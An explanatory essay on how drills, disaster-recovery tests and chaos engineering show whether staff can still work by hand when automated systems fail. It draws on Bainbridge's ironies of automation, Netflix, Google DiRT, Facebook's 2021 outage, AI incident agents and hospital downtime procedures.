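# Drills, disaster-recovery tests and chaos engineering as checks on whether people can still do the work by hand

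## Fallbacks, manual skill and the kinds of test

A fallback is the way a service continues, perhaps more slowly or in reduced form, when its usual system is unavailable. When electronic records go down, hospital staff write on paper. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot flies by hand. If a bank's fraud-detection software stops, the bank may send doubtful payments to human reviewers. Organisations that automate work usually say they could fall back like this, and that assurance is one reason people accept a system that will some day fail.

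Some organisations test the assurance that people can still do the work by hand. They switch the system off for an afternoon, stage a failure, or hold an unannounced exercise. Emergency services and armies hold drills. Computer departments run disaster-recovery tests, in which they rebuild a system or move it to other machines as though the original had been destroyed. Some software companies practise chaos engineering: they deliberately break parts of their own live service in controlled experiments, after writing down what they expect to happen. Any of these tests may reveal something about manual capability, though some reveal very little. Manual capability is what the present staff can do to a stated standard without the automated system, as opposed to what the written procedures assume they can do.

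### What a fallback needs

A fallback needs equipment that works without the failed system, a procedure people can use, people with the skill to carry it out, and enough of those people to keep going until the usual system returns. The equipment may be as simple as blank forms and a printer that does not depend on the network. The procedure helps only if it still matches the way staff work and they can get to it, which they cannot do if the only copy is on the server that failed.

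*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats equipment, procedure and skill as separate matters, saying that an organisation should test its systems, exercise its plans and train its people. Staff numbers and endurance are easier to forget. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) includes them in a sample objective, to test whether a national crisis cell can operate at full capacity for 48 hours. Manual work often takes more people than the automated version did, so a ward might have the forms, the instructions and nurses who know how to use them, but too few nurses to keep going through a second night.

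Checking people's skill is harder than counting the forms or reading the manual, and that skill can fade without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. It considers process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, where a computer handles normal running and a human operator stands by for abnormal conditions. Designers automate partly because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave that same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

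Taking over by hand requires control skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones send it swinging around the target. The fine parts of the skill, such as how far to move a control and when, suffer most from disuse, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. People take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Rusty operators add to their workload because they have to correct their own poor adjustments.

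Working out what has gone wrong takes knowledge, which also fades with disuse, since people recall quickly what they use often. Bainbridge added that operators acquire this knowledge only by acting on the plant and seeing the result, so most classroom teaching will not last without practice. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run the plant by hand, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. If the people who passed a drill learned the job before the automation arrived, their success is weak evidence about the people who will replace them.

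Watching the machine is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions as they happen.

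Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impossible, they need simulators, but unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so the training has to teach general strategies. Her last and most quoted irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training humans. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a numerical version of this. In its model, the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their fallback skill constant rises as the AI becomes more reliable, reaching 75% in software development and 92% in radiology. These figures are sensitive to the assumptions (under one alternative setting, radiology falls to 67%), and it is hard to imagine a hospital buying a good image reader and then having its radiologists work nine cases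 in ten without it.

Bainbridge argued from the laboratory and industrial studies of her time and did not measure how fast skills decline. Later research broadly supports her argument. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that skills decay with disuse, and faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones.

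### Why the loss stays hidden

The figures that managers collect usually describe people and machines working together, and they can mislead about how well people work alone. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 354 people online to solve fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant, preloaded with the answers, for the first twelve problems, and the other group had no help. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group had done better on the first twelve, but it solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the other group, and skipped more of them.

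Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their experiment. They excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but a weak participant with an AI assistant could still pass the screening, which may have left more weak people in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, so they provide evidence about missed practice and reduced effort, but not about how an established skill fades over years. Still, an employer who saw only the first twelve answers would have misjudged which group was more capable.

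A larger trial by Bastani and colleagues in 2025 found the same pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised high-school mathematics students' practice scores by 48%, but on later exams without the AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that guided students step by step largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), so the effect on learning depends on how people use the help as well as on whether they have it.

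Testing staff is a better check than asking them how they would manage. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI help and then without it. In the unassisted rounds they did not reliably beat players who had never had help, yet they rated their own success higher. Among 97 assisted players, those who scored better with the AI tended to score worse without it. That correlation does not prove the AI made anybody worse, since weaker players may have relied on it more. Either way, assisted performance would be a poor guide for a manager trying to predict who could cope in an outage.

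An organisation can lose manual skill by making sensible economic decisions. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. In their simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% at the moment the checker fails. With an excellent checker, it catches 99.3% in normal operation but 21.5% when the checker fails, because it has had less and less reason to pay for practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the same decline one decision at a time: people hand over a task because the machine does it better, they lose some skill for lack of practice, and that makes the next handover look even better.

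### Three problems that look alike

When a person takes over and does badly, they may have lost the skill, or they may not have been following the situation. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for an operator's running picture of what the plant is doing and is about to do. Operators in manually run plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. Someone who takes over in a hurry from an automatic system has to act without it, however skilled they are. The automation may also have masked the fault, since a controller can keep correcting for a fault until it is beyond control.

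The third explanation is deference, which researchers call automation bias. People miss what the machine fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Gan and Gan, who distinguish all three problems, cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts were susceptible too, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a catalogue of risks from AI agents at work, includes the same problem. Its largest group of scenarios under lost capability, 17% of the whole collection, concerns workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. That figure is a share of scenarios and doesn't measure how often this happens in offices.

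Each problem has its own remedy and needs its own test. Practice restores a faded skill, but it does little for a person who needs ten minutes and a good display to catch up with events. Switching the machine off exposes lost skill but not deference, because there is no advice to defer to. To test for deference, the testers have to leave the machine on and plant wrong advice. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if tests of this kind make it fail artificially often. A thorough briefing at the start of a drill gives participants the picture of events that they would lack in a sudden failure.

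### The kinds of test

Testers can check a fallback in several ways, which run roughly from weak to strong according to how closely they resemble a real failure.

The weakest kind of test is a document review, in which somebody reads the plan and checks that it is complete and up to date. This can show that a procedure exists and has no obvious gaps.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency and staff say what they would do. The Cabinet Office's annexes contain a template report on a four-hour tabletop exercise in which an organisation loses all its computer systems without notice and then, a day later, its office. The sample findings are that participants did not understand the crisis-management structure well and that the continuity plans lacked detail or were hard to get hold of. According to the template, the exercise was "not a test or assessment of individuals competencies".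 The Cabinet Office also describes a "stress test", in which a more adversarial facilitator challenges the participants' assumptions. Both exercises consist only of discussion, so nobody has to do a manual task such as writing out a legible drug chart.

A restoration test checks whether a stored copy of a system or its records can be brought back into use. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal power to halt AI systems, recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test restoring them, since an isolated copy can survive the failure of both the AI and the mechanism for stopping it. A failover test goes further by moving the service from its usual system to a standby, perhaps by cutting the power to the original, which is one of the tests Grance and colleagues suggest. Both are serious tests of equipment, but they involve only a few technicians. If a failover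 goes perfectly, nobody else notices it or has to do anything by hand.

In a live exercise, staff carry out the work under the failure conditions. Other exercise labels do not always mean this. In what Grance and colleagues call a functional exercise, people perform their duties in a simulated environment, and the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* adds that such exercises usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* covers a broader class, operations-based exercises, in which people actually respond, for example by mobilising staff, and which can reveal shortages of resources.

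Most live exercises are announced. The Cabinet Office regards it as best practice for participants to have had role training or a briefing first, because otherwise they spend the exercise learning their roles. But an announced exercise tests people who have had time to prepare, and perhaps people a manager chose to put on shift. An unannounced exercise, in which participants don't know the time or, usually, the scenario, tests whoever is on shift, at their current level of practice. It is more disruptive, and in a hospital or a power station it may be unsafe.

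Fault injection in live operation is at the far end of the range. Testers deliberately cause a failure in the real service while customers are using it. This tests the equipment under real load and may also test the staff on duty. It can show whether people still have the manual skill only if the fault reaches them. If automatic defences absorb it, the test succeeds without the staff doing anything. Because customers bear the risk, testers also have good reason to keep the fault small and short.

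| Test | Equipment | Procedure | Skill | Enough people for long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | No | That it exists and is current | No | No |
| Tabletop exercise | No | Gaps and confusions | Knowledge of the plan only | Only what participants claim |
| Restoring from backup | Yes, the stored copies | Restoration steps only | Technicians only | No |
| Failover test | Yes, the standby system | Switching steps only | Technicians only | No |
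| Announced live exercise | Yes, what staff use in it | Yes | Yes, after preparation | For the length of the exercise, with expected staffing |
| Unannounced live exercise | Yes, what staff use in it | Yes | Yes, as it stands that day | For the length of the exercise, with actual staffing |
| Fault injection in live operation | Yes, under real load | If staff have to use it | If the fault reaches them | Seldom, because faults are short |

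The order is only a rough ranking. Restoring from backup sits above a tabletop exercise because it involves carrying out a real task, but the tabletop may be a better test of whether the ward staff know where the paper forms are.

### Reversible delegation

Handing work to a machine is reversible delegation if people could take the work back within a stated time and do it to a stated standard. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) uses "reversibility" to mean whether someone can correct a particular error before it does serious harm. Delegation can be reversible even when a particular error is not. For example, a firm may be able to go back to writing its own letters even though nobody can unsend one that an AI system has posted to the wrong customer.

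Financial regulators already work with a stated limit of this kind. UK firms must identify their important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each (the most disruption they can tolerate) and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms should apply the same approach to AI, although it fits AI badly. Conventional systems tend to stop when they fail, but an AI model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. In his example, a credit-scoring model meets a new kind of customer and its decisions drift, but every availability measure remains normal, so a limit based on the length of an outage is never triggered. A commitment to take work back within four hours is therefore of little use if the four hours start only when somebody notices the problem.

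People may also be unable to resume the work after an AI system is turned off. *AI Debris* (2026) points to organisations that expect human ability to return once the system has gone, but find that they lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. According to *The Law of Stop*, existing continuity rules deal with emergency operations and recovery, but neither they nor the rules written for AI require an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI.

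Plenty of delegated work arguably does not need to be reversible at all. Bainbridge thought the machine should shut a process down where doing so is simple and cheap. Gan and Gan allow that an organisation may need few or no human reserves if it has a second, independent checker, can safely postpone its decisions, or can bring in outside experts in time. Keeping people in practice takes money and slows the work. The case for it is strongest where the service cannot stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and where no second system is independent of the first. On the largest scale, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that delegation to AI amounts to permanent human disempowerment only if realistic means of restoring human control are also gone.

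An organisation that claims it could take the work back needs a test result to support the claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on the answers to six questions.

- What did the testers remove? Taking away one screen, one supplier or the whole network leaves staff with very different amounts of help.
- Who took the test? Volunteers, the most experienced shift and last year's recruits may give three different answers.
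- How much warning did they have, both of the date and of the scenario?
- How long did it last? Staff can sustain for an hour a pace that they could not keep up for three days, and a backlog takes time to build.
- What standard did they have to meet? "They coped" is not a standard. A share of errors caught, a number of patients seen or a time limit is, and a test of error-spotting has to count false alarms too, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get full marks.
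- What did the test miss? It may have left out night staffing, a second failure at the same time, a fault that nobody announces, or the one colleague everybody rings when the manual runs out.

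## Fault injection at Netflix, Google and Facebook

A streaming company can deliberately break its own live service in ways that a hospital or a power station cannot, because a film that fails to start is only an annoyance. For years Netflix has run Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers behind its live service. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain in *Chaos Engineering* that the aim was to make the company's engineers write software that keeps working when a server disappears. Chaos Monkey runs only in working hours, so that any weakness shows up when people are around to repair the damage. By the time the paper came out, all of Netflix's engineers routinely designed their services to survive the loss of a server.

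### The Netflix method

Netflix runs its reliability experiments on the live service because the service is too large to copy in full. Its engineers change the service hundreds of times a day, so they can't follow the old advice to install proven equipment and then leave it alone. Because any change may undo a defence that worked last month, they automate the experiments so that they can keep repeating them.

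An experiment needs a measure of the steady state, or how the whole service behaves when nothing is wrong. Netflix uses the number of customers who start a video each second. That number rises and falls in much the same pattern every day, and engineers have looked at it so often that they have a feel for which dips are ordinary. The experimenters predict that a particular fault will barely change the number, then try to disprove the prediction by injecting the fault for one group of customers and comparing them with a similar group left alone. They choose faults that really happen, such as a dead server or a slow reply.

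*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Netflix service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If this bookmark service breaks, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. To check this, an engineer tells Netflix's experiment platform, ChAP, to make requests to the service fail and to monitor the group of 180 servers that sends them. ChAP sets up two small copies of that group, with two servers each. It sends traffic from a random 1% of current users to one copy, where everything works. Traffic from another 1% goes to the other copy, where every request to the bookmark service returns an error. Because the copies are equally small, a difference between them probably comes from the fault and not from the unusual set-up.

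Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is about five minutes old, so ChAP keeps a separate count of successful and failed video starts that updates every second. If the experiment harms customers too much, ChAP stops it automatically. Otherwise, when the experiment ends, ChAP removes the copies and a statistical program compares the groups.

Other rules limit the damage. ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five. Experiments running at the same time may together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of the three regions where Netflix has servers. ChAP runs no experiments while engineers are moving customers out of a troubled region. The groups can also be much smaller than 1%. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, for an earlier version, in which each group gets 0.15% of the traffic for 30 minutes.

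Some of the faults the experiments found concerned timeouts, which set how long a program waits for a reply before it gives up. In one case the engineers delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. The program calling that service could handle only a limited number of requests at once, and soon all its slots were filled with requests waiting for replies. It then stopped calling the service for a while and sent everyone a default response. The engineers responded by shortening the timeout. Other experiments showed that a service mattered more to the business than its owners had intended. The 2019 paper mentions "several cases" but gives no totals, so nobody outside Netflix can work out how many experiments it took to find a fault, or how many faults the experiments missed.

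At least one fault did get past the experiments. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope if a certain service returned errors, but in a real incident none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, and the tool couldn't imitate that kind of failure. A fault that stops one unusual brand of television from playing anything may also go unnoticed, because few customers in either group of an experiment own one.

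### Which failures the experiments leave out

Few teams at Netflix volunteered to run experiments, even after a central team had built the platform and offered to help. The central team then wrote a second program, Monocle, which generates experiments by itself. Monocle ranks the links between services by multiplying four numbers:

criticality = type × traffic × (1 + number of retries) × number of connected links

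The type is 100 if a protective layer of code surrounds the request, usually with a default response in case it fails, and 1 if not. Traffic is 0 if the link handles under 0.1% of incoming requests, 10 if it handles 0.1% to 1%, 100 if it handles 1% to 10%, and 1,000 if it handles more. A protected link that half of all requests use, with no retries and one connection, scores 100 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 = 100,000. Monocle then multiplies this by a weight for the kind of experiment, which is 3 for an outright failure, and by a safety score of +1 or −1.

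If a link has no default response, or if an engineer has recorded that losing it stops people watching, the safety score turns negative and Monocle doesn't run the experiment. This sensibly protects paying customers, but it also means that the automatic experiments cover only failures that Netflix already has some defence against.

In these experiments, the software supplies a default response, which Netflix's engineers call a fallback. For example, a customer whose personal recommendations have failed sees whatever is popular that week. The experiments are therefore a very good test of automatic recovery. Netflix always runs them in office hours, but engineers don't have to do anything when one succeeds. Chaos Kong, a monthly exercise, comes closer to testing people. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so engineers act as though one has gone down and redirect Netflix's customers there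 to the other regions.

When Chaos Monkey was new, it presumably gave engineers a supply of small breakdowns to fix. Once everybody had designed for the loss of a server, those breakdowns mostly stopped. Customers benefit, but engineers get less practice at repair, and the failures they still face are the ones nobody designed for. Bainbridge made the same point about process plants. The Netflix papers don't examine what happened to the engineers' repair skills, so for Netflix this is an inference.

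### DiRT at Google

Google's programme tests people as well as software. Site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running, founded DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering. It grew out of role-playing exercises. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider account, describes an annual event that lasts several days and takes the work of hundreds of staff. The organisers break live systems and bar critical staff, subject experts and leaders from taking part, which shows whether a repair depends on one particular person.

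The event is expensive, and it has caused accidental outages and lost Google money. A command centre watches every test and can undo one that gets out of control. This makes a test safer than a real disaster but less realistic, because the people who could contain the damage are awake and waiting. The command centre also makes bolder tests possible. In one year the organisers took down several groups of servers and some offices without notice.

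The first events were modest. Teams wrote tests for their own services, and the organisers accepted some useless ones to get people to take part. Later the organisers switched off the main servers that hold the company's program code, and discovered several important functions that relied on them and had no copy elsewhere. After those repairs, they simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Google has its headquarters, by taking down a data centre that housed many internal systems.

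Some teams were prepared and switched their services from the data centre to the workstations in their offices. But the offices were in Mountain View, close to the simulated earthquake, so the organisers disconnected the campus too, which took the standby systems offline. The loss of the data centre had also broken the systems that check people's identities, in a way that few had expected, and most teams were locked out of their own computers. With nothing left to do, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company cafés.

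Engineers elsewhere in the world then had to cover for their colleagues in California around the clock. They had the expertise, but the alerts were still going to Mountain View, and redirecting them depended on a system that the earthquake had knocked out. A system for tracking internal approvals switched to its standby correctly but was useless, because everyone who could approve anything or name another approver was in Mountain View and out of contact.

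Google had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first drill, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. On a later call, somebody put the line on hold, and everyone else had to listen to the hold music because there was no way to remove a caller. The increase from one person to more than 100 is one of the few numbers published about DiRT. It shows that staff can learn a procedure between drills, but not whether they could have managed a crisis once they were on the line.

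Another test simulated a long power cut at a data centre. To keep its generators running, the site had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. The organisers expected staff to use the documented process for emergency spending, but nobody there knew where to find it. Staff looked for another way, and an employee offered to put the whole six-figure bill on his personal credit card, which would have kept the power on even though the procedure had failed.

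Testing the standby systems alone would not have revealed most of these faults. The approvals tracker would have passed an ordinary failover test, and a reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong with the written emergency spending process. The organisers found the faults because they cut off access to the building, the network and the managers at the same time.

In *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013), Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, described some tests that came closer to checking whether people notice a quiet failure. Her team sometimes had someone put corrupt data into a system to see how long it took to find the problem. Other tests went wrong for mundane reasons. The team once tried to simulate a network that was losing data, but did it when hardly anyone was using the service, so no amount of lost data made a noticeable difference.

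### What Hurricane Sandy added

Hurricane Sandy hit the New York area in October 2012. Krishnan said Google's equipment came through it well, but many of its staff struggled. Some had flooded homes or family emergencies, and others had no power, no internet or no way to find out whom to contact. So many of them turned to the managers running the response that those managers couldn't keep up. "Sandy corrected a lot of our assumptions," Krishnan told Claburn. The drills had removed experts and offices, but the remaining staff hadn't had to deal with flooded homes.

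During the next DiRT, while the incident managers were dealing with the main problem, the organisers flooded them with messages from imaginary colleagues who were stranded or wanted to know if Google would pay for an expensive flight. Krishnan was surprised by how well the managers organised themselves and worked through the requests. She also thought that relying on heroic effort in a disaster was a bad plan, because people who work very long shifts burn out. A drill that lasts a few days can only begin to test for burnout.

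DiRT also lets a team skip a test if it already knows that its service can't survive the failure. The team declares the service failed in advance, and the organisers leave it running. A service can pass only by going through the test. By 2013, according to Krishnan, hardly any applications still needed the exemption, which suggests that teams were fixing the weaknesses they had declared.

The rule would suit manual work too. An organisation can skip the disruption of a drill when a department says it couldn't manage without its software, because that is probably true. A department that says it could manage should have to prove it in a drill, since it has an obvious reason to make the claim.

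### Facebook's storms and the outage of 4 October 2021

Hurricane Sandy also worried Facebook. The storm came within 30 miles of one of its main data-centre sites and within a few hundred miles of another, which held the primary copies of its databases. Meta, Facebook's parent company, recalled in *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023) that Facebook had only three major sites at the time and was not ready to lose one. Facebook responded with a programme of exercises called storms. It started with many small drills, according to SiliconANGLE (2016), and grew until engineers were disconnecting an entire region of the live service to see if the others could carry its load.

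On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than six hours. Facebook explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, an engineer had issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on the company's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command instead disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it but failed to because of a bug.

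A second failure followed automatically. Facebook runs servers that translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If those servers can't reach the data centres, they are designed to treat this as a sign that their own connection is faulty and to withdraw the routes that the rest of the internet uses to reach them. This is a good precaution when one site loses its connection, but with the backbone down every site withdrew its routes at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook.

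The engineers now had to repair a network using tools that ran on it. They couldn't reach the data centres in the usual way, and the emergency connection was down too. Many of the internal tools for investigating an outage also needed the name servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter, even with physical access. Facebook later argued that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

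Storm exercises had given the engineers experience of restoring a region gradually, which they now needed to do. The electricity use of individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged the power supply or caused a new round of crashes. Services came back without another general failure, and Facebook credited the drills with giving the engineers the confidence to restore them. This was the company's own view one day later, and there is no way to know how the recovery would have gone without the drills.

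The restart was rougher than that first account suggested. *Building Resilient Monitoring at Meta* (Meta, 2023) describes a second phase, in which tens of thousands of engineers and thousands of reconnecting systems all queried the monitoring systems at once. Some of the monitoring systems faced four to ten times their usual daily peak and worked poorly for several hours.

Facebook's storm drills had never taken down the whole backbone, so engineers had always had a working network from which to make repairs. Years earlier, Google's simulated earthquake had exposed a smaller version of this problem, when the change needed to redirect alerts depended on a system that was down. A recovery test can seem thorough without testing the tools engineers need to make repairs.

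### After the outage

Meta considered keeping a second monitoring system on another company's computers, which would have survived a repeat of the 2021 failure. It rejected the idea partly because of the cost and the difficulty of choosing which data to copy. Another reason was that engineers would be unfamiliar with a system they never used day to day, and so would be worse at using it to find the fault.

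The monitoring teams did adopt regular tests. About every 30 days, each monitoring system moves its work from one region to others. Software picks the day and moves the work without human help, and the engineers on duty expect no loss of quality, so they mostly don't notice the tests. The tests proved useful later, when gas shortages threatened the electricity supply and Meta ran some of its largest monitoring systems for several days without a big European data centre.

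The storms also grew harsher. From the winter of 2022 Meta shut down and restarted whole regions in exercises it called Power Storms. In the first attempt, the program that shuts down all the others also shut itself down before it had finished. By June 2026, according to Meta (2026), the company was cutting the power to large working regions, and engineers avoided any preparation beforehand. After the cut, they waited about as long as they would need to react in a real incident before isolating the region from the rest of the network.

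Meta built up to this through new regions that had no users yet, replicas of working ones, and then its smallest live regions. The large regions it finally switched off handled storage, data analysis and AI work. It had not yet done the same to a region handling live user traffic. Restarting was much of the difficulty, because the software that starts every other service may itself need some of those services to be running. Meta built tests to catch these circular dependencies early and a recovery kit to break any that the tests missed.

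One loop did reach the live service. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a faulty update made the program that manages one data centre's services stop jobs it should have left alone. One of those jobs was a service the program itself needed, so the program stopped too, and the engineers couldn't undo the update in the normal way. They moved users to other data centres, and most people saw only a brief outage. Then the engineers used special recovery tools to start the program by hand with the faulty code disabled.

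Lopreiato and colleagues describe a problem that Netflix's experience hinted at. Automated checks constantly tested the recovery tools, but engineers rarely used them because big outages had become so uncommon. An engineer who seldom uses a tool may fumble with it under stress, so their team made regular recovery drills compulsory. They don't report how long engineers take in these drills or how often engineers fail them, so the drills are evidence that a large company takes the problem seriously, but not of how big the problem is.

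### AI tools and the responders' practice

The small incidents that once gave engineers practice are now going to AI systems. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that repairs faults in Microsoft's cloud network. One agent classifies the problem, another plans a repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The agents learn procedures partly from records of how human engineers solved earlier incidents. Malik reports that they fix over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes rather than the hours people took. Unfamiliar failures still need human engineers. Malik works for Microsoft and does not say how many incidents that figure is based on.

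If the agents fail too often, the whole system can switch to a mode in which they only suggest repairs and people carry them out. But Malik begins his case for the agents by saying that incidents multiply as the network grows and the number of engineers can't keep pace. The fallback would return the work to the people who he says were already too few, and who have had less practice since.

The agents gain more independence by meeting targets, one of which is a low rate of human overrides. The rate may be low because the agents are right, or because engineers have stopped checking, a sign of automation bias. Malik lists no target for how well the engineers do on their own, so the agents could gain independence while the engineers become less able to do the work by hand.

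*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an AI assistant at Amazon Web Services that left people in charge of repairs. The assistant read each new incident report, searched the team's runbook (its written instructions for dealing with faults) and posted advice, usually within about 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, it also suggested improvements to the runbook after each incident. The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks, with eight engineers who took turns on call.

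D'Antonio and Xie saw the time to resolve incidents fall after the third week, and the engineers wanted to keep the assistant. But for incidents that came from automatic alarms, the weekly figures give an average resolution time of about 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The assistant worked on every incident, so there was no comparison group, and D'Antonio and Xie warn that many outside factors affect these times.

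One clear advantage of the arrangement as a fallback is that the runbook is still there if the AI isn't. The runbook grew from about 61,000 words to nearly 76,000 in the first eight weeks. The study was not designed to measure whether the engineers could have solved the incidents without the assistant, or whether they would have been slower than before it arrived.

Great Circle, a consultancy that helps companies manage incidents, applies Bainbridge's argument to engineers, who used to learn which services were fragile by fixing them. If AI does that work, their knowledge of the system may be six months out of date when an incident starts, even if they use no AI during the incident itself. The consultancy acknowledges that earlier automation also eroded knowledge, and that the benefits usually outweighed the loss. It thinks AI is different because it takes over more kinds of work, and faster.

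Others describe the same problem. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, points out that organisations call in people for their expertise and then tell them to follow the runbook. By the time someone joins the response, the automation may already have tried several repairs, so they have to work out what it did as well as what went wrong. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response tools, expects that engineers will have to answer for systems they have never touched, "with less practice than before".

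None of these writers measures the loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies of declining skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, but those studies cover AI use in general, not engineers responding to incidents. The closest thing to evidence from incident work is about deference to bad advice, not lost skill. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, Reed has discussed research in which people did much better than usual when an AI's diagnosis was right, and worse than people with no AI when it was wrong.

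The usual proposal is to replace the lost practice with game days, in which a team responds to a staged failure. InfoQ's report, which draws on a discussion organised by the training company Uptime Labs, recommends game days, simulations and chaos engineering. Great Circle suggests a scenario in which the AI tools are down and the team has to investigate a fault by hand. It also suggests that engineers do some ordinary work manually, such as releasing new software at quiet times, and compares this to the regular training that airline pilots must take. Great Circle and Uptime Labs both sell help with incidents, so they would gain if companies took this advice.

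Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gave a talk called *Can Claude Fix Itself?* about using AI models in incident work. According to his speaker's biography, when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, goes down, he has to fix it without Claude.

Great Circle proposes running its scenario as a tabletop exercise, in which nobody would have to find the fault. A team could learn more by timing its engineers as they diagnose an old incident they haven't seen, using its records and with the AI switched off. Doing this before the AI tools arrive and again a year later, with comparable incidents, would measure the loss of skill that many people are warning about.

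## Hospitals working on paper when the records system is down

A hospital can't try out a failure on 1% of its patients, as Netflix can with its viewers, but its computers still fail. Doctors and nurses use an electronic health record to keep patients' histories, order drugs and tests, and read the results. When it fails, they turn to a downtime procedure, the written method for working without it, mostly on paper.

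### From screen to paper

Staff first have to work out that the system is down, and why. An intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London once lost its clinical system for eight hours without warning. Staff could open offline charts on any networked computer if only the server had failed, or print charts from a few designated computers if the network had failed too. But the network was failing in patches, so at first nobody could tell which problem they had. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report that the lack of a hospital-wide plan added to the delay.

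Whoever takes charge then has to tell everyone, without using email or phones that run over the same network. ONC, the US health department's office for health technology, suggests calling people on mobile phones from a prepared list. This advice is in *Contingency Planning* (2025), the latest edition of a guide in the SAFER series on the safe use of electronic records.

Next, staff open the read-only copy, a second set of the records that they can read and print but not change. ONC recommends updating it at least every hour and testing it every week. The laboratory procedure at the University of Toledo has staff log in to the copy with their network credentials, while a supervisor prints reports from a separate backup computer. Staff may use the copy only during a downtime. This rule presumably stops people from working with out-of-date records on an ordinary day, but a technician may then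 see the copy for the first time during an outage. Meta rejected a second monitoring system partly because its engineers would have been similarly unfamiliar with it.

During an outage, all new information goes on paper. Doctors write orders for drugs, scans and blood tests on forms, without the computer's automatic warnings. Nurses record each dose by hand, and runners take the forms to the pharmacy and the laboratory. New patients get temporary numbers, which somebody must later match to their permanent records.

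*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory at a 300-bed hospital on the US East Coast works when the records system is down. Staff register each sample under a special downtime number. The analysers still work but have lost their connection to the hospital's systems, so technicians enter the orders and copy out the results themselves. Someone checks every printed report for dangerous values and passes those straight to the doctor. Staff send out the other results in batches, by fax or by hand.

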